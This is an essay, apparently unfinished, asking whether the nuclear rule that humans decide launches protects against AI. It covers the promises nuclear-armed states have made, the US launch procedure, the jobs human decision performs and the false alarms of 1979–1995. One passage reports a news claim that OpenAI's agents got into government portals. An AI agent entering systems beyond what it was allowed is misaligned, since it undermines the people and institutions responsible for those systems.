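# Does the rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons work for AI systems?

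## The nuclear rule and its extension to AI

The United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan have all said publicly, in one form or another, that humans, not machines, will control their nuclear weapons. The other two states with nuclear weapons are Israel and North Korea. The seven states' policy is the best-known case of a human-decision rule, under which no person or machine may take a given action until a person has decided on it.

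The rule applies to nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a government orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Computers have done part of that work since the 1950s, mainly by turning radar signals into warnings. AI has reopened the question of how much of the work to leave to computers, and governments have begun to extend the rule to AI in other fields. In November 2026 a member of the US cabinet announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

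The practice and the stated policy together form a tempting precedent for anyone who has to approve an AI system. They may reason that if a person decides whether to launch nuclear missiles, a person should decide here too. Whether that gives real protection depends first on what the nuclear-armed states have promised, and they have not all promised the same thing.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

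*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026 by the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, collects the main statements. Several come from papers that governments submitted to review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | Words | What the words cover |
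|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Britain, France and the US, in a joint paper for the NPT conference | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The steps before and after the decision |
| October 2022 | US, in the Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy | a human "in the loop" wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on nuclear use | The same steps |
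| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence act | The use of AI should leave intact the requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions | Carrying out the order |
| November 2025 | China, in a white paper on arms control | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility, and control of weapons systems in general |
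| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| May 2026 | US, in its national report to the NPT conference | a human "in the loop" for the President's nuclear decisions "in all cases", from informing them to executing them | The steps before and after the decision |
| 2026 | Russia, in its national report (unofficial machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, without naming a step |

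These differences matter once AI is used in the launch process. Before a head of government decides whether to launch, people and machines collect warning information and select what to show the leader. Afterwards, crews carry out the order. Britain, France and the United States promised human involvement both before and after the decision. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a state could let an AI filter every warning that reaches its president without violating the statement. Congress applied its phrase "positive human actions" to carrying out the order, but not to the warning.

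The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 report says "in all cases" instead. Read strictly, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the chain might satisfy the newer text. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and its drafters probably meant it that way.

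France's 2026 report refers to the commitment of August 2022. Britain had already stated in June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how it used AI. Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

The phrase "in the loop" comes from the vocabulary of autonomous weapons. Under a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself, but the operator can step in to stop it. If the operator is asleep, only the weapon with a human on the loop keeps attacking.

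That definition fits an officer at a firing console much better than it fits a warning system, which does not engage targets. Governments have not settled what a human must do to be "in the loop" when a system informs a president. According to the Arms Control Association, they have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Researchers have proposed ways to verify such commitments. In December 2024, Russia opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

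Other states have tried to turn the separate promises into a common demand. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a UN press release, the Assembly demanded that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, people keep control and oversight of the systems that command them and carry communications about them, including systems that contain AI. This demand is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement because it covers sensors and communications as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons.

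Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States voted against it and against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the objection that the companion resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. A government can be sincere about its own promise and still refuse to let the General Assembly hold it to one, but each nuclear power then remains the only judge of whether it has kept its promise.

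### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Meanwhile, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers who had mostly discussed autonomous weapons began in 2023 to give more attention to military AI as a whole. A rule requiring human decisions across that field would be much broader than the nuclear rule.

President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the outcome on CNBC. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". ("SI", for "super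 intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Later in the interview he put it a third way: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. A rule covering any military decision would include the choice of a single target or the route of a supply convoy. A rule covering only major actions would leave both to the machine, and Bessent did not say which actions count as major. Being "involved" is also not the same as deciding, since an officer who is notified that the machine has acted is, in a sense, involved. The nuclear statements are vague in places too, but everybody knows what a nuclear weapon is, so it is clearer when they apply than when Bessent's rule does.

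The agreement also appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Chinese account differs in substance. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should cooperate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not record Trump agreeing to this, and it does not mention military actions. 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's report in Chinese, give the same sentence and add that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation.

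On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that would have been a natural place for a rule on AI but does not mention it. The four points of the full text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war, which the three leaders again said "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards nobody would be forced to comply, and that Trump said he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good.

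So the extension of the nuclear rule to military AI rests, for now, on one cabinet member's spoken account. It may still matter, because unwritten understandings between leaders sometimes hold, and an American official who says this on television makes it a little harder for his government to do the opposite. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the extension would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA he fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, even though a human would still formally make each decision.

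### AI agents, "superhuman" systems and two test cases

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Given a goal, the agent picks a step (open a file, run a program, send a message), reads the result and picks the next step, until it judges the task finished or runs into a limit. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian news report on the Shenzhen meeting, describes agents as tools that do tasks online with minimal human intervention. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. Agents matter for a human-decision rule because one human instruction may lead to hundreds of actions that nobody decided on individually.

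The word "superhuman" needs more care, partly because the administration's name for AI is confusing. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for something that surpasses human intelligence, as defined in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), whereas Bessent's "SI" covers any AI a military might use. Most existing systems are superhuman at only some tasks. A chess program beats every living player but can do nothing else. A program that reads radar returns might find faint tracks that no analyst would notice, yet be worse than a junior officer at judging whether an attack that day made political sense. Calling a system superhuman is therefore of little use unless one specifies the task, and a person may be well placed to check one part of its work but unable to check another.

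Two simplified examples show how much AI systems can differ. In the first, an AI in a nuclear command post ranks objects in radar and satellite data by how likely each is to be an incoming missile. It shows the ranking to the officers on duty but cannot launch anything. In the second, a company runs 30,000 AI agents that change software, answer customers and place orders around the clock.

The 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States covers the command-post system, because ranking warnings is part of "informing" a decision, but the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not. Of the statements since 2022, only Xi's remark that AI should remain under human control is broad enough to cover the company's fleet, and it does not indicate who should decide what.

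### How to judge a borrowed precedent

Anyone who wants to apply the nuclear rule to either system is reasoning by analogy. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, recommend in *Thinking in Time* (1986) listing the similarities and differences between the old case and the new before drawing any lesson. One of their cases is the American swine flu scare of 1976, when officials had the 1918 pandemic in mind and vaccinated some forty million people against an epidemic that never came. The similarities to 1918 were vivid, and few people had set out the differences with the same care.

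A list of differences does not show which ones matter. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie offer a way to sort them in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They argue that a policy never produces its effect alone but depends on "support factors", and may do nothing where those are missing. Their usual example is an experiment in Tennessee, which showed that pupils in smaller classes learned more. California then cut class sizes across the state. It had to find thousands of extra teachers and rooms quickly, and the hoped-for gains largely failed to appear. The Tennessee result had depended on good teachers and adequate rooms, which nobody there had needed to notice because they were already in place.

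This gives three questions about the nuclear rule. Did the human decision prevent launches that would otherwise have happened? What circumstances allowed it to? Do those circumstances hold for the AI system at hand? In the nuclear case, a support factor is an enabling condition, a circumstance without which the human decision would not have worked as a safeguard. Suppose an officer recognised a false alarm because he had several minutes and a separate sensor to consult. The time and the second sensor are then enabling conditions, and a rule that keeps the human decision but not the time leaves out something the safeguard needed. Differences that don't affect an enabling condition, such as missiles being made of metal and agents of software, can be ignored.

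This is a stricter test than much of the literature applies. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, covering the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics often dismiss such comparisons because AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands and hard to monitor, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy remain valid despite these differences. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help people describe rivalry over AI and identify exactly how it differs from the Cold War. Nuclear history also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, on one reading because it would have locked in the American lead, and a plan for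 AI with the same flaw would risk the same rejection. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed such a plan.

Hatz's defence is persuasive for those uses, but it does not extend to the human-decision rule. Adopting that rule for an AI system transfers a policy directly, which she accepts would require close similarity. Her review is not evidence for or against the borrowed rule, because human authorisation is not among her four problem areas and her search excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to AI-enabled weapons and military decision support.

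Two of the cautions she collects do apply. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the Manhattan Project for its lessons about AI, notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote on the Baruch Plan, point out that the sample size is one. There has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with machines making the decisions to see whether more missiles would have been launched. The absence of an accidental nuclear war is therefore, on its own, weak evidence for the human-decision rule. Better evidence has to come from what a person at each post in the process could see and could refuse to do.

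## What the human decision does in a nuclear launch

A US president might order a nuclear attack after officers report incoming missiles, or might give the order when officers do not expect it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, takes this distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver and shows that the United States designed its procedure around incoming missiles. That case leaves the least time, and a mistaken warning could start a war, so it is the better one for examining what each person does.

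### From detection to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of that half hour. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, co-founded Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Much of the procedure is secret, so his times are informed estimates. The last column of the table combines his account with Knight-Boyle's.

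| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust and send the data to US command centres | Nobody has anything to decide yet |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way | The teams and their commanders |
| 4 to 9 | Officers call the president and any advisers they can reach | The commanders, by judging that there is no threat |
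| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response | The president |
| 10 to 17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the president deliberates | The president |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code | The president; a wrong code also halts the order |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews | Nobody has the authority, though officers may refuse an illegal order |
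| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order's codes, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal | Four of the five crews in a missile squadron, if they all refuse |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Nobody |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

The warning teams work at Strategic Command in Omaha and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. If they have some confidence in the warning, they normally bring increasingly senior people into a conference call, adding the president last. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the intermediate steps and connect the president immediately.

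The briefing takes about a minute. It covers the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, which Blair describes as mainly civilian deaths in Russia. The responses come from a book that a military aide keeps near the president. Planners prepare them long in advance, and lawyers check them against the law of war. President Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, so planners cut it down to a short list. A president may also wait for the warheads to land, or ask for a response that is not on the list, though in a crisis there would only be time to plan a small strike.

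Waiting is important because a president who decided quickly would do so without radar data. Satellites detect a launch at once, but ground radars do not detect the missiles until 10 to 15 minutes after launch, when the president has already heard the briefing. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could land in about 15 minutes, which on Blair's timetable is before the president has made a choice.

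The president's code, on a card known as the "biscuit", shows the war room that the speaker is the president. It does not launch or unlock anything. The war room then sends a message of about 150 characters with the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and a code that crews compare with one in their safe. Submarines could begin firing about 15 minutes after receiving the order, but bombers would need hours to reach their targets.

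### Sole authority

Until the president joins the call, several people can end the process by concluding that the warning is false. After that, only the president has the authority to decide. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted the policy that the "Chief Executive" decides on the use of atomic weapons, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president does not have to consult anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

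Even the defence secretary does not have to confirm the president's launch order, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). Advisers on the call with the president only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair reports that in exercises and real missile alerts over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command.

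Officers may refuse a launch order on one ground, that it is illegal. At a 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, testified that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that an order must meet the legal tests of necessity, distinction between soldiers and civilians, and proportionality. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

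Blair had four objections to relying on such refusals. The war room sends the order straight to the crews, so the generals best placed to question it receive it no earlier than the crews do. The legal tests give an officer no ground to refuse an order that is lawful but terrible. Military training and law instill obedience to civilian leaders so thoroughly that officers are unlikely to refuse, and refusing might weaken civilian control of the forces. Finally, the generals who offered this assurance never explained what would make an order illegal.

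Launch crews could block a launch only if almost all of them refused. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and it takes the votes of two crews to launch them. One rogue crew therefore can't launch the missiles alone, but two crews can even if the other three refuse. No one can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

When the president calls the military unprompted, nobody faces a deadline. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He thought the officer who received the order should ask for more information and bring in advisers. According to Blair, submarines would also surface to confirm an order if the alert level had not been raised beforehand. So people below the president can delay an unprompted order and might talk the president out of it, but none of them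 has a formal veto.

### How often people had to judge a warning

The president's decision is the best known, but other people make judgements about warning data every day. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated false alerts in June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and counted how often people made these judgements in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

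At that time, officers could hold three kinds of conference about a warning. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts assessed the data. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a missile attack conference included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
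|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven conferences a day, with a possible threat roughly twice a week. Some of the 3,703 routine conferences only followed a change in a sensor's position or set-up, so not all of them were false alarms. Many others began with a real signal that someone had to explain. Natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off heat that resembles a missile's exhaust, and a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect some of those events. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year by NORAD's estimate.

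The president did not take part in any of these conferences. Hart and Goldwater concluded that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could order any action in response.

GAO's 1985 audit, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that false events in the warning system had not stopped. In 2018 Blair wrote that the growing number of missile launches around the world had made threats harder to assess, and that officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times in the previous decade or so. The kinds of false alarms that did not reach the president in 1980 might do so now, but there is no comparable public count for recent years.

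### Five jobs

In these accounts the human decision does at least five jobs, and different people do them.

The best-known function of the human decision is to authorise the launch. Feaver's testimony at the same hearing, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), describes an "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. If they might fail when ordered, an enemy might hope to disable them by striking first. The president's decision determines which requirement applies. Codes, safes and pairs of keys let everyone further down the chain of command check that the decision came from the president.

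The second job, filtering out false alarms, belongs mostly to the duty officers, who compare sensors and check whether the readings make sense together. According to a Pentagon memo on the 1980 alerts, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, missiles fly so fast that a partly automated system has to combine the sensor data and present it to leaders "for decision", but its automated parts may produce ambiguous data.

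People also slow the process down. On Blair's timetable, 21 minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the first American launch, and better evidence arrives during that time. A machine with authority to fire could act within seconds. The system's designers tried to keep the delay short, and the former CIA director Michael Hayden has said that the system was "not designed to debate the decision". The delay is much more useful when the president orders a launch unprompted, because then nobody has a reason to hurry.

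A human decision also gives the public someone to hold responsible, since voters can remove a president and historians can blame one. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, said that nuclear weapons must be under political control and that this is why no general or defence secretary may order their use.

Finally, the people in the chain may be reluctant to use the weapons. President Truman said of the atomic bomb that "this isn't a military weapon", because it kills women, children and unarmed people, and that it had to be treated differently from rifles and cannon. The president hears an estimate of civilian deaths before choosing. Feaver wonders whether the crews would carry out the order, given what they now know about nuclear war. This is the hardest of the five jobs to observe, because nobody can count the orders that a president never seriously considered.

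Feaver adds that removing people from the launch sequence has been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of leaders has understood that this would be "foolhardy in the extreme". He grants that people also create risks. Blair, for example, knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

### Is the president's part already thin?

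Some people who know the system well think the president decides much less than the procedure suggests. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said military planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair calls this "jamming" the president. He writes that in some situations the president may get a briefing as short as 30 seconds and six minutes or less to decide, while everyone else involved works from a checklist and expects the president to authorise a response. President Reagan complained in his memoir of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

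The president also has to rely on what others report, since he cannot inspect the satellite data himself. He may never have practised a launch. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* quotes a retired general, Dan Karbler, who believes Reagan was the last president to take part in a launch exercise. That is one man's recollection, but it fits the other accounts.

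This problem may date back to the first use of nuclear weapons. Truman insisted in his memoirs that he made the final decision on when and where to drop the atomic bomb. But the first detailed memo he read about the project was already written on the assumption that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. According to Knight-Boyle, the army's leadership issued the written order for the attack with the approval of the Secretary of War and the Chief of Staff. Truman was responsible for the bombing because he could have stopped it and did not, but other people had largely shaped the decision before it reached him.

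According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders of the current system reply that the president can always wait for better information, because submarines would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later. They also doubt that a president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out Russian attack. The option to wait answers the claim that the president has no choice, but it does not answer Butler, who had run the nuclear forces and argued that the procedure pushes a frightened person towards one of the choices.

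Butler and Blair seem to be right about the president during an apparent attack. Their criticism applies much less to the duty officers, who handled thousands of signals in 1979 and 1980 without having to involve the president. The phrase "in the loop" used to cover both groups. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), it has meant in practice that people check and analyse warning system reports, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision. A rule that copies only the launch decision, by having a senior person approve the action at the end, provides authorisation and responsibility but little protection against a false alarm.

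A machine could weaken the human role without being involved in the launch decision. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have reported that an attack was under way in November 1979, when a training tape was running on an operational computer. He writes that recognising the mistake took someone who could look beyond the sensor data. The Arms Control Association proposes keeping the warning system separate from the system that authorises a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other.

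### The enabling conditions

The five jobs of the human decision depended on at least seven enabling conditions, most of which the nuclear-armed states did not have to create for the purpose.

- **Decisions are few.** Presidents hardly ever face the question of a launch, and the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 faced a possible threat about twice a week. They could give each one their full attention.
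- **Each decision is distinct.** When the president wants to discuss strike options, officers open a separate, formal conference, and the resulting order names a plan and a time. Nobody can start a nuclear war by approving a series of small steps without noticing where they lead.
- **There is time.** In March 1980 missiles that Soviet troops launched in training led to a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles would land in Soviet territory, according to a record at the National Security Archive. Five minutes was enough for a well-defined check. It is much less clear that seven are enough for a president, and Feaver thinks the best reforms would be those that give the president more.
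- **Evidence comes from independent sources.** Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so a single natural event is unlikely to fool both. After the false alerts of June 1980 the Joint Chiefs told commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless data direct from the sensors confirmed them, as another document at the National Security Archive records.
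- **The person understands the question.** A trained officer knows roughly what a real attack would look like on the screen. A president knows what it means to destroy a city, though probably not what distinguishes one war plan from another.
- **One person is answerable.** Everyone in the chain knows whose order it is, so neither the president nor an adviser can later claim that the decision was really someone else's.
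- **The weapon does nothing by itself.** Kehler told the senators that "nothing happens automatically". If the president hesitates, the line fails or the crews refuse, the missile stays in its silo behind a coded lock.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it holds so completely. It makes inaction safe, at least against an accidental launch, so even an absent or undecided person is a safeguard.

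In the earlier example of the nuclear command post, the AI that ranks sensor data does not change the president's authority or the passivity of the weapon, but it could make the evidence less independent and weaken the officers' understanding of it. With the company's 30,000 agents, almost every condition is in doubt, starting with the condition that there are few decisions.

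## Whether human judgement prevented accidental launches

The duty officers who dismissed thousands of harmless signals in 1979 and 1980 did their job well, but that alone does not show that they prevented a war. Human judgement would have prevented one only if a machine wrongly reported an attack and someone stopped a response that would otherwise have followed. People usually cite four false alarms as evidence that this happened. In each one, a person judged the warning to be false, and other evidence also indicated that it was.

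### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the false alarm to software that staff were using to test NORAD's computers. The software simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Reporters had heard, incorrectly, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

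The picture was realistic, and NORAD's operators did not immediately see that it was false. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a military aide in the White House, forwarded Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had found none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference declared the alarm false in less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board.

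A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If that is right, NORAD was still mistaken at least two minutes after the question was settled in Brown's account.

The best-known story about the November alarm may actually describe a later one. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. But Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and the alarm that came in the early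 hours was on 3 June 1980. On either date, Brzezinski's own judgement was leaning towards retaliation, and the other sensors changed the outcome.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews still started their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

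Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip that had put 2s where a routine message should have contained 0s. Three days after the first alarm, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

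The officers judged the data correctly but handled the rest of the response less well. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data. Officers who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real warning.

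### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The alarms were false, caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the new Soviet warning satellites rarely encountered. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had little evidence for judging the warning. According to Boing Boing's *The story of Stanislav Petrov*, a panel showed the warning's reliability as high, and a full check of the system would have taken ten minutes.

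Petrov decided that the alarm was false because, according to Physics Today, an American attack would have begun with a barrage, he doubted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar evidence was weak when he first made up his mind, because radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, suggests that one interpretation may have dominated Petrov's thinking so quickly that he was unaware of the uncertainty. Petrov told reporters that he had a funny feeling in his gut.

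Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular claims that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors and that doing so prevented a nuclear war. He writes on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov called to insist it was false. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed it. Soviet plans also assumed that the country would absorb an attack before retaliating. On a warning alone, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces, and nobody would have launched until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

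Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision took courage. The system's designers were proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the signals, and Petrov contradicted the computer. He told reporters that if he had reported a real attack, nobody would have said a word against it. Podvig adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov did not know either.

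### January 1995: a rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar operators. The rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, in height and speed. It was flying away from Russia, but Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that it crossed the path American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. It could therefore have been the first shot of an attack, meant to blind Russian radars with an explosion high in the atmosphere.

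Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and would have shown that no missiles had been launched from them. The satellites could not watch the oceans for Trident launches, which may be why, according to later reports, the Russians tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

The next day President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. If so, this is the only one of the four alarms that reached a head of government. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts, which describe the incident as anything from "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to a publicity exercise. Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin and quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him a day later. He rates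 the incident's danger three out of ten. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that it had produced "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness".

### Separating the causes

| Alarm | Other sensors | Political tension | The attack on the screen | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Relations strained, no crisis | Large and realistic | Compared the screen with data direct from the sensors |
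| 1980 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Higher, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Random numbers that differed between command posts | Compared screens by telephone |
| 1983 | Ground radars showed nothing | Very high | Five missiles | Judged that five were too few |
| 1995 | Satellites saw no land-based launch but could not cover submarines | Low | One missile, flying away | Waited and kept tracking |

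No single cause explains why all four false alarms ended without a launch. Low political tension may help explain the outcome in 1995 but not in 1983. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the KGB, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year. The apparent attack was implausible in 1980 and 1983, which made the decision easier, but the one on the screens in 1979 was convincing. Other sensors detected no attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but this was only partly true in 1995.

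Still, other sensors help only if someone consults them and believes them. It is well documented that people did both in 1979 and 1980. Petrov's task was harder, since he judged the computer's report implausible before he had much evidence against it. These cases barely test the rule that only a president may order a launch, because the warning teams ended three of the alarms, and probably the fourth, before a president had to decide.

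Judgement of this kind sometimes meant departing from procedure. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that the duty officer should technically have called in Brown, Brzezinski and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered doing so but did not. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

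### Why most alarms are false

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence, shows why these officers were right to be sceptical. The numbers here are illustrative because RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States does not seem to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

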